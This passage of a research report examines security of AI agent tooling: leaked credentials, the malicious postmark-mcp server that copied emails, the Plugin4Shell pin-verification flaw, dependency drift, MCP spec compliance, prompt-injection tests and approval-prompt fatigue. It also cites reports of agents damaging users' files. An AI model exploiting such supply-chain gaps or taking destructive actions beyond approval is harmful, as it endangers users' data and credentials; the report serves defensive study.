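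Skills seem to leak far fewer keys. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in 238,180 skills, perhaps because authors expect strangers to read a skill but think of a settings file as private.

GitGuardian advises developers to keep secrets out of MCP settings files and to exclude those files from version control. If a key leaks, its owner has to cancel it, because deleting it from the file leaves it in the Git history and other people may already have a copy. Many owners don't cancel their keys. In January 2026, more than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked.

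### Copied permissions

There is no known count of how many quick-start snippets grant broad permissions, or of how many people keep those permissions after copying them. Examples are easy to find, such as the OpenClaw guides that turned off safeguards.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social-science paper, gives a more careful example in its appendix. Its settings for Claude Code allow every shell command and file edit without asking the user. They also block access to the web and to some files that hold credentials, and they turn on a sandbox. The combination is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but someone who copied only the list of allowed actions would let the agent run commands and edit files without the blocks or the sandbox.

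According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch on either of Claude Code's two riskiest permission modes, one of which skips ordinary approval prompts. This protects people who download a project without reading its settings. Copied files can still be unsafe, however. For example, the settings in the social-science paper avoid most prompts through a list of allowed tools.

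Developers also copy safety rules that aren't technically enforced. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 of these files that were public. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules the study's method found had an equivalent among Claude Code's built-in controls, depending on how exact the match had to be. The study didn't check whether the files' owners had switched those controls on.

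The built-in controls check commands and file locations, so a rule against running a particular command can become a setting that blocks it. They don't check the contents of a commit, so anyone who copies a rule against committing passwords or keys still needs a separate secret scanner to enforce it.

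## Plugins and servers that change after installation

Many copied skills never receive an update, but when users install plugins and tool servers from a registry, a later version can replace the one they approved. The new version runs with the same permissions, even if nobody has read it. Red Hat (2026) describes this risk for Claude Code plugins. Unless the version is pinned, reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever code is in the repository at that moment. The user agrees to the installation but does not separately approve each script and tool server that the plugin later uses.

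The usual defence against unwanted changes is a version pin, a setting that fixes an installed package to one exact version. It blocks some changes but not all.

### postmark-mcp

In September 2025 a developer published postmark-mcp, a tool server on npm that let agents send email through Postmark, a service companies use to send email. Koi, which later uncovered the ClawHavoc campaign, reported that the first fifteen versions worked as described. From version 1.0.16, the server also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Unlike the ClawHavoc skills, which were malicious from the start, this package had a clean record when people began using it.

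That record was only two days old. According to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, the package first appeared on 15 September and had its last release on 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates the malicious version to 17 September. A tool could be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, as Koi warns, but this package's fifteen clean versions came out in about 48 hours, so a long list of releases is poor evidence of a long history.

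Looking up the publisher would not have helped much either. Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer from Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub. Koi found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own server of the same name, which was on GitHub.

Koi reported 1,500 downloads of the package a week, while Paubox reported 1,643 in total before it disappeared from npm. These figures are compatible because the package was online for only about ten days. Koi also guessed that 300 organisations were using the server and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. Koi based this on assumptions about how many downloads were in use and how much mail each organisation sent, and its report names no organisation that lost mail.

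The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions but had deleted the package by 25 September. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. OSV's public record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September. Deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from users' machines, where installed copies could go on forwarding mail.

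Pinning the version would mainly have helped people who installed the package in its first two days, because they would have kept the clean code in 1.0.15 or earlier. For the remaining eight days or so, the newest version was malicious, and a new user who pinned it would have kept the backdoor.

### What a pin leaves open

Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* recommends pinning versions because "a pinned version cannot be silently swapped underneath." This is largely true of a package's own code on npm, where a publisher can't reuse an old version number for new code. But the package's dependencies can still change, and pinning only works if the installer delivers the version the user asked for.

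A pin also can't stop a remote server from changing, because the operator can update the code without touching the user's settings. Most changes aren't malicious, but they can still cause problems. *MCP Servers Change Under You* (Dubey, 2026) describes six incidents at a WordPress agency that relies on MCP servers for customer support, publishing and other work. They included expired sign-ins, missing tools and failed connections. Dubey warns that an agent may carry on as if nothing had happened, and recommends regular tests alongside pins.

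A pinned version can also become unavailable. When the Python package registry PyPI quarantined LiteLLM over a compromised release, it blocked every version of the package. According to KubeDojo's *Supply Chain Defense Guide*, this broke builds even for projects that had pinned a safe version. Keeping a local copy of important packages avoids that problem, but somebody then has to maintain the copies.

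### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can pin a plugin more strictly by tying it to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact state of its code. Reviewers read that code once, and every user should then receive the same code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a plugin pinned this way as safe from later changes to its repository.

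AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, found a gap in this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned code but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Sakis, 2026), so the malicious code might arrive without the user doing anything.

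*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares a plugin's code with the pin after fetching it and stops if they don't match. Marketplaces can't do this check for the agent, because the agent fetches the code itself.

AIR Security found the flaw in May and reported it to all four vendors in June.

| Agent | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released a fix on 16 June and confirmed it to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
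| Codex | OpenAI released a fix, which AIR verified on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix on 27 September | None |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | None |

Sakis says GitHub's only public answer was that its hosting platform already prevents the attack. That protection covers plugins stored on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and AIR reports no reply from Microsoft about Copilot itself. Google directs Gemini CLI users to its successor, Antigravity, and those who stay with Gemini CLI can't expect a fix.

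Anthropic fixed the flaw within weeks but didn't mention it in the release notes. OpenAI's changelog has a short line about verifying plugins. Digital Matters found no CVE and no advisory from any of the four vendors. A user who had frozen Claude Code at an older version and relied on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to think this release mattered for security.

The missing check is well established, since AIR demonstrated it and OpenAI's changelog describes a matching repair. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" is much less certain. It estimates how many agents had the flaw, not how many were attacked, and Sakis reports no known attacks as of 21 September. A user with a vulnerable agent was in danger only if they also had a plugin whose repository was under an attacker's control and, except with Gemini CLI, hosted somewhere other than GitHub.

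In AIR's earlier research, a test skill that it planted reached more than 26,000 agents. In a separate project, it took over the repositories behind 925 skills, which it says affected 134,000 agents. Neither project depended on Plugin4Shell, so these figures can't be used to estimate the flaw's reach, but they suggest that an attacker could realistically start by gaining control of a trusted repository. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says the flaw did not affect, so it benefits if customers lose confidence in the alternatives.

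### Pinned servers with changing dependencies

Even when the installer fetches the right version of a tool server, the packages the server depends on can change. The server's developer may allow several versions of a dependency, and the installer then chooses one, often the newest. Each dependency can have its own dependencies, whose versions are chosen the same way. A lock file fixes these choices by listing an exact version of every package. Many lock files also contain a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents.

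Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports a finding from the security company Corelight's own lab, where an administrator's workstation was set to run one exact release of a community-built server. Over five weeks, with no change to the settings, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

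The server's maintainers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but the launcher, uvx, did not use it. uvx downloads and runs Python packages from one line of settings, much as npx does for JavaScript. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it resolved the dependencies again from PyPI. Most launches reused an existing environment, but the workstation had 19 separate builds of the same release, roughly one every two days.

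Zorz mentions no malicious package among the changes, and some of the new versions may have contained security fixes. Still, a server can install a hijacked release if it rebuilds while that release is online, which may be for only minutes or hours. On this workstation, malicious code would have had valuable access because the agents' servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

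Attackers have already compromised packages of this kind. In September 2025 they published malicious versions of 18 widely used npm packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that the official TypeScript kit for MCP depends on them indirectly. A server's author could therefore have passed on malware without changing the server's code, and pinning only the server's version would not have prevented this. The malicious code mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets. In June 2026 a worm on PyPI targeted packages with MCP-related names and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants, according to Zorz.

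Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry. Some did this at every launch. Others did so only when someone installed the server or built a new image of it, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities. The 35 servers weren't a random sample, so the result can't be extended to MCP servers in general. James Lagermann, the Corelight director who found the problem, told Zorz that every administrator he had asked was using at least one affected server, but he didn't say how many he had asked.

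Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that distribute them. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

### Keeping locked software up to date

Corelight also tested a remedy by pinning five servers to exact commits, installing each one once from a lock file with hashes, and launching the installed copies directly with update checks turned off. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of installed packages never changed. Two weeks is short, but the uvx server had been getting a new build about every two days, so the difference is convincing.

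But locked software goes out of date. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

On 20 October 2026, MCP's maintainers published five advisories for the official TypeScript SDK. One high-severity flaw could send a client's responses to a different client. A server locked to an affected version would have kept the flaw until someone changed the lock file. But KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that three of the five flaws required developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. Automatic updates alone would have left those servers vulnerable. Local servers that only use stdio were not affected.

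Lock files let reviewers see every version change before a project accepts it, and they let developers return to a combination of versions that worked. Nesbitt (2026), in *In Defence of Lockfiles*, considers them one of the best features of modern package managers. Some developers would rather do without them. Mike McQuaid suggested that they may have been a bad idea, since people ought to keep upgrading. Nesbitt agrees that everyone should update regularly, and a lock file doesn't prevent upgrades, though somebody has to decide to make them. Nesbitt's argument is stronger for agent tools, where an unnoticed change can run with access to a user's passwords and keys.

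### Remedies and their cost to volunteers

No single remedy covers all three cases, and the cost falls on different people.

| Remedy | Effect in these cases | Work for a volunteer maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| A lock file that the installer uses | Would have stopped the changes in Corelight's lab | Little at first, then a new release whenever a dependency needs a security fix |
| A check of the fetched code | Closes the gap behind Plugin4Shell | None, if the host's developers build it in |
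| Signed releases | Would not have stopped a publisher from signing the malicious postmark-mcp | Setting up signing and protecting the keys or accounts it relies on |
| Review of each update | Could have caught the change in postmark-mcp | Time for every release, or a second person to read it |

Checking the fetched code gives volunteers the most protection for their effort, because a few companies can add it to their hosts and protect every plugin author at once. There is little excuse for leaving it out of Copilot. A community proposal called Seal, described on samy-blog, would go further by recording a hash of every file when a user reviews a plugin and checking the files again before the agent loads them. It needs no signing keys or servers, but it would also raise an alarm after every legitimate update, and users who see many harmless alarms may stop reading the changes.

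A valid signature shows that a release came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe. It helps if an attacker takes over a download site or a publishing account but not the key. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* recommends that organisations require signed statements from their suppliers and ask about the security practices of open-source maintainers. A company can reasonably demand this from a vendor it pays, but an unpaid developer may decline.

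Of these remedies, only reviewing updates deals directly with a publisher who turns malicious. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, advises organisations to review community packages before adopting them, pin them internally and review them again before moving the pin. In postmark-mcp, the malicious change was a single line, so a person comparing the two versions could have noticed it. Dependencies make this much harder. In Corelight's lab, 23 packages for one server changed in five weeks, or at least four or five updates a week. Lagermann says the servers he maintains are checked for known vulnerabilities every night and fixed the next morning. That is a good standard for a security company, but a volunteer with a day job is unlikely to meet it. Archestra found that about one MCP server in ten is the work of a single person, so many projects have no second reviewer.

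Volunteers would benefit more if launchers used a project's lock file by default. The community server in Corelight's test already had one, so its maintainers would have had no extra work. However, users would then depend on the maintainers to pass on security fixes, and an abandoned server would stay on its old packages indefinitely. Launchers could reduce this risk by warning users when a locked package has a known flaw.

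Another option is a waiting period. An installer that refused any release less than a few days old would avoid most hijacked versions that disappear within hours, with no effort from the maintainer. It would also delay urgent fixes, so users would need a way to make exceptions. A waiting period only helps if somebody else spots the problem before it ends. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was online for about eight days, longer than many people would want to wait for an ordinary update.

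## How far the labs' safety guidance is followed

Anthropic, OpenAI and the maintainers of MCP publish advice on avoiding security flaws in agent tools. Tool authors nearly always follow the parts that software or a reviewer checks, but they follow the rest less reliably, including some parts that are mandatory under the MCP specification.

### Requirements and advice in the MCP specification

In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers need a good reason to ignore, and OPTIONAL leaves the choice to them. The table combines rules from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026), both part of the July 2026 version.

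| Subject | What the specification asks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Servers validate all tool inputs | Required |
| Access | Servers have proper access controls and limit how often callers can use a tool | Required |
| User consent | Hosts ask before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs | Advice |
| Tool annotations | Servers label what a tool does, for example that it only reads data | Optional |
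| Trust in annotations | Hosts treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server | Required |
| Login | Remote servers have a login | Optional |
| Type of login | Remote servers with a login follow the specification's OAuth rules | Advice |
| Access tokens | Servers with an OAuth login accept only tokens issued for them | Required |

A server that breaks a requirement doesn't conform to MCP, but nothing stops its developer from publishing it. Some requirements are also vague. The specification doesn't define "proper" access controls, so a developer could reasonably argue that an open weather server needs none.

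The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This isn't binding, because the "must" is in lower case and the same page says that such words are binding only in capitals. The page also acknowledges that MCP can't enforce principles like this one itself. However, Model Context Protocol does require consent for one-click installation of a local server.

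### The July 2026 login changes

When a user logs in to a remote server through OAuth, a login service checks who they are and gives the host a token for that server. An agent may use a dozen servers with different login services, and the host has to keep them apart. Most of the login changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) help hosts do this.

- A login service should name itself in its reply. If it does, the host must check that this is the service it contacted, so that it doesn't send one service's login code to another.
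- Hosts must store the credentials from each login service separately and never use them with a different one.
- Hosts that register automatically with a login service must state what kind of app they are. Some services had been rejecting desktop apps.
- The maintainers deprecated this kind of automatic registration. A host should instead identify itself with a web address where it publishes a description of itself.

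*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) also describes clarifications on how to find the right login service, stay logged in during long tasks and request extra permissions. Tabata points out that none of these ideas are new to OAuth.

Under the release, the host checks the login service's name only if the service sends it or advertises that it will. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, is wrong to call the check mandatory, though the maintainers expect to make sending the name compulsory in a later version. Login also remains optional, although Jaiswal, writing a week before the release, expected OAuth to become a requirement. The changes therefore do nothing for servers with no login, and Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of the servers tested.

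Ending automatic registration could matter more than the other changes. Zhou and colleagues found 114 servers whose login service let an unknown app register any return address. Under the new method, the login service checks that address against the app's published description. But the old method will keep working for at least twelve months, so the weakness won't disappear soon.

The release also removed sessions from MCP, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now has to issue its own identifier. If the server has no login, anyone who obtains the identifier can use it, so the specification advises authors to make it long, random and short-lived. Akamai credits the release with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers now have to build these protections themselves.

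### Tool descriptions on 100 popular servers

In July 2026, Shi, Fu and colleagues at Tongji University published *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, which includes a survey of how developers describe their tools. They ranked GitHub projects by stars, screened them by hand and kept 100 MCP servers. They connected to each server and collected 1,856 tool definitions in total.

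All 1,856 tools had the three fields that MCP requires: a name, a description and a definition of the inputs. Developers had little choice about these, since a host needs them to use a tool. Annotations and icons are optional. Only 325 tools (17.5%) had annotations, and none had an icon. Because the survey counted tools, a few servers with many tools could greatly affect these percentages.

Annotations are only hints, so a tool without them isn't necessarily unsafe. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), however, hosts should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, including that it can make destructive changes. Some hosts apply this rule more strictly than others. A malicious server can also label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so an annotation doesn't prove that a tool is safe. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a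 label that it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each host decide how much weight to give the labels.

Shi and colleagues also classified the tools' descriptions. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 130 (7%) included security information, such as a limit on access or a warning about misuse. The specification doesn't require this information, and many tools have little to warn about. But about 18% of the tools gave access to databases, files or a terminal. Even if all 130 descriptions with security information belonged to this group, more than 60% of the group would still have had none.

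### The 53 known flaws and their repair

Shi and colleagues studied 53 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 35 came from CVE records, which also covered servers outside the 100 popular ones, and 18 came from public issue reports on those 100 servers.

In 43 of the 53 cases (81%), unchecked input could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. Command injection accounted for 27 of these. Most of the 53 flaws therefore probably violated the specification's rule on input checks. The 81% figure doesn't show how many servers break that rule, because the researchers looked only at servers with known flaws.

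The average fix changed 204 lines of code in three or four files, though a few very large changes could have raised these averages considerably. Of the 41 flaws that maintainers tried to fix, four were still exploitable afterwards. For example, a server that converts web pages to text originally checked only that the web address wasn't empty. The maintainer added a filter for private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that it could be bypassed.

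| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, treated as high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fix, treated as low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| A reply but no fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Fixes took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report, excluding any time the maintainer spent on an earlier private report. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped counting.

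Shi and colleagues call maintainers' response "generally slow and inadequate". This seems harsh for software that is often written by volunteers. Maintainers responded in 50 of the 53 cases, and fixes took, on average, well under the 90 days that researchers often allow before publishing. But these projects were popular or had a CVE, so obscure or abandoned servers may do much worse.

### Written guidance

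Developers can pass security advice to their coding agents through instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, for example with a rule to check inputs when writing a new tool. Most files contain no such rule. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files and testing content in 75.9%. Yan cites a study of 12,110 rules files for the code editor Cursor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. The two security figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of files and the second is a share of instructions.

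These studies covered all kinds of software, and some developers may keep their security rules elsewhere, such as in permission settings. Still, the difference between testing and security is large. Developers quickly notice when an agent doesn't run the tests, but a missing input check may go unnoticed for years.

Written rules influence agents. Yan cites an experiment in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the share of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. But agents don't follow rules consistently, and they rarely look for guidance on their own. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study in which agents working on open-source projects opened the project's policy on AI contributions without a reminder in only 12 of 347 runs. It also cites tests of ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks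 and 67.0% when the agent had only the rules in its prompt.

Tool authors can also warn the model in a tool's description. Shi and colleagues tested this with 792 malicious prompts on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without a warning, attacks succeeded in 63.9% of cases. A warning about the right type of flaw reduced this to 9.1%, and a warning about the wrong type reduced it to 12.8%. Asking the model to reconsider each tool call reduced the rate to 3.2% without any warning and 0.13% with the right one.

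Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from prompting the model to be careful, regardless of the warning's content. Adding a warning takes much less work than a 204-line repair, but it leaves the flaw in the code. The test also used only malicious prompts, so it doesn't show how often a cautious model would refuse legitimate requests.

### Defaults in development kits

A development kit can apply a safety rule even if tool authors have never read it, but it can also stop careful authors from following one. In *MCP plugin*, GitHub user jhb-dev reported that the MCP plugin for Payload, a content management system, gave authors no way to add annotations to their tools. The plugin generates tools for finding, creating, updating and deleting records, so it could probably annotate most of them automatically, and one change would then cover everyone who uses it.

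The kits released in July 2026 make it easier for a server to ask for consent. A tool can now pause mid-call, return a question for the user and continue once it has an answer. In Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the database company Supabase says it couldn't easily support such questions before. It now plans to use them before a tool runs a query that would delete data. Few hobbyists would have built this feature themselves, but they still have to decide when a tool should ask.

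Input checks are harder to automate. A kit can check that a tool expecting a file path has received text, but only the tool's author knows which files it should be able to open. A kit could require the author to name the permitted folders before a file tool will start, a safeguard similar to the warning OX Security proposed for launching local programs.

There is little direct evidence on how far kit defaults change authors' behaviour. The Tongji survey found the required fields on every tool and annotations on fewer than a fifth, which suggests that authors are much more likely to provide information when the software requires it. But filling in a name is also much easier than judging what a tool might destroy. A better test would be to make annotations compulsory in a popular kit and check how many are accurate.

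### Admission rules of plugin directories

Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of tools that users can connect to their products, and both require labels, called annotations, that the MCP specification leaves optional. Anthropic's directory policy requires servers to provide all applicable annotations. It also requires remote servers that need a login to use OAuth, and local servers to have reasonably current dependencies. Under the policy, authors agree to respond promptly to security issues.

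Anthropic reports that missing annotations are the most common problem with submissions and account for 30% of rejections. The rule therefore blocks submissions from many authors who wouldn't otherwise have added annotations. Anthropic doesn't state how many servers it rejected or how many authors added annotations and resubmitted, so the rule's effect on the directory is unknown.

OpenAI checks tool annotations more closely. Its submission system imports them, and authors are asked to explain why each tool's annotations match its behaviour. Authors have to correct wrong annotations on the server, and explaining them isn't enough. OpenAI lists incorrect or missing annotations as a common cause of rejection. Its *Plugin guidelines* also cover plugins that contain only skills, which have no tool annotations to check.

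Some developers find OpenAI's reviews hard to follow. In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose submission was rejected asked whether reviewers also expected a value for a label that the company's documentation lists as optional. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, another developer said they had been rejected twice without learning which tool was at fault, and that the review address blocked their replies. Two complaints don't show how common these problems are, but naming the tool in rejections would save developers time and probably produce more accurate labels.

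Passing a review is also weaker evidence of security than users might assume. Anthropic states that "Verification isn't a security audit." A reviewer can confirm that a tool has the right label without noticing that its code is vulnerable to command injection.

Directory rules mostly influence authors who want access to the labs' own users. Anthropic charges no fee for a listing and promises one review process for all. But according to Manufact, a company that hosts MCP servers, authors need a Team or Enterprise organisation on Claude to submit a remote server, as well as public documentation and a privacy policy. A hobbyist can avoid these requirements by publishing on GitHub, npm or the official MCP registry, whose format has no place for tool annotations.

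### Approval prompts in the host

Approval prompts could protect users even from a badly written tool, if users read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most detailed public figures on how users respond to them.

| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts bypassed | 25% |
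| Users who have ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |

The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it doesn't show that most users have switched approvals off. The 25% is a better measure of how often people work without prompts, but it counts sessions, and a few heavy users could account for many of them. Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rate was already 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes skipping permissions altogether as "unsafe in most situations".

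To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the prompts. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

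Users pay more attention when a question seems worth answering. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) suggests a similar conclusion. Of its 16 participants, 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The researchers then tested a system that let participants approve a limited range of actions at once. Participants chose limited permissions in 46.3% of cases, up from 13.3%, and the system could approve 41.9% of tool calls without asking again.

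Unclear approval prompts have also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Since the study included only cases that went wrong, these numbers don't measure how risky either situation is.

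Past approvals are a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A host that learned from those approvals could grant permissions its user never meant to give.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions, lets safe ones proceed and blocks those that seem destructive or send data where it shouldn't go. It would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic, which created MCP, has therefore moved away from the MCP specification's advice to ask users for confirmation. That advice isn't a requirement, and Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that ordinary confirmation prompts work badly.

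The evidence for replacing manual approval with auto mode is good but less complete. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode's check, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check helps.

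*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make users choose between constant permission prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. Claude Code partly addresses this by letting users add rules that auto mode must never override. Like the fix for Plugin4Shell, a check in the host protects users without any work from tool developers. But it doesn't help people who use other hosts, and OpenClaw still lets its agent run commands without approval by default.

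### What volunteer maintainers can manage

Following all of the labs' safety guidance takes time that many maintainers don't have. Model Context Protocol reports that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else. A company can give that work to a security team, but about one in ten MCP servers has only one developer, according to Archestra. If that developer works unpaid in the evenings, even an ordinary 200-line repair could take a week or more.

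AI has also made it easier to report possible flaws, but someone still has to check each report. The number of AI-written reports that reach the maintainers of tool servers isn't known. If the reports were like the alerts in Trend Micro's audit, maintainers would have to read about 25 for each exploitable flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers faced a related problem in March 2026, when they received a large number of proposed code changes.

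A maintainer who ignores a report may be short of time rather than indifferent to security. Researchers can help by verifying a flaw before reporting it and including a tested fix, as Datadog did for Anthropic's Postgres server.

Much of the newest guidance is written for companies. McCaffrey presents the July 2026 release as making agents "ready for the Fortune 500", and the Agentic AI Foundation calls it the release that platform teams have been waiting for. Tabata writes for enterprise architects and notes that many organisations already run the necessary login systems. Hobbyists usually don't have these systems. SecurityWeek expects that even companies' in-house developers and security teams will have a lot to learn over the next twelve months.

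This emphasis on logins is understandable, because companies run many of the remote servers where a login matters most. Under the specification, local servers should take credentials from the computer's environment rather than use its OAuth rules, so their developers avoid most of this work. The main tasks for someone publishing a small local server are checking inputs, labelling tools accurately and keeping dependencies up to date. A short guide to those tasks, with working code for the common cases, would probably help hobbyists more than another article on enterprise logins.
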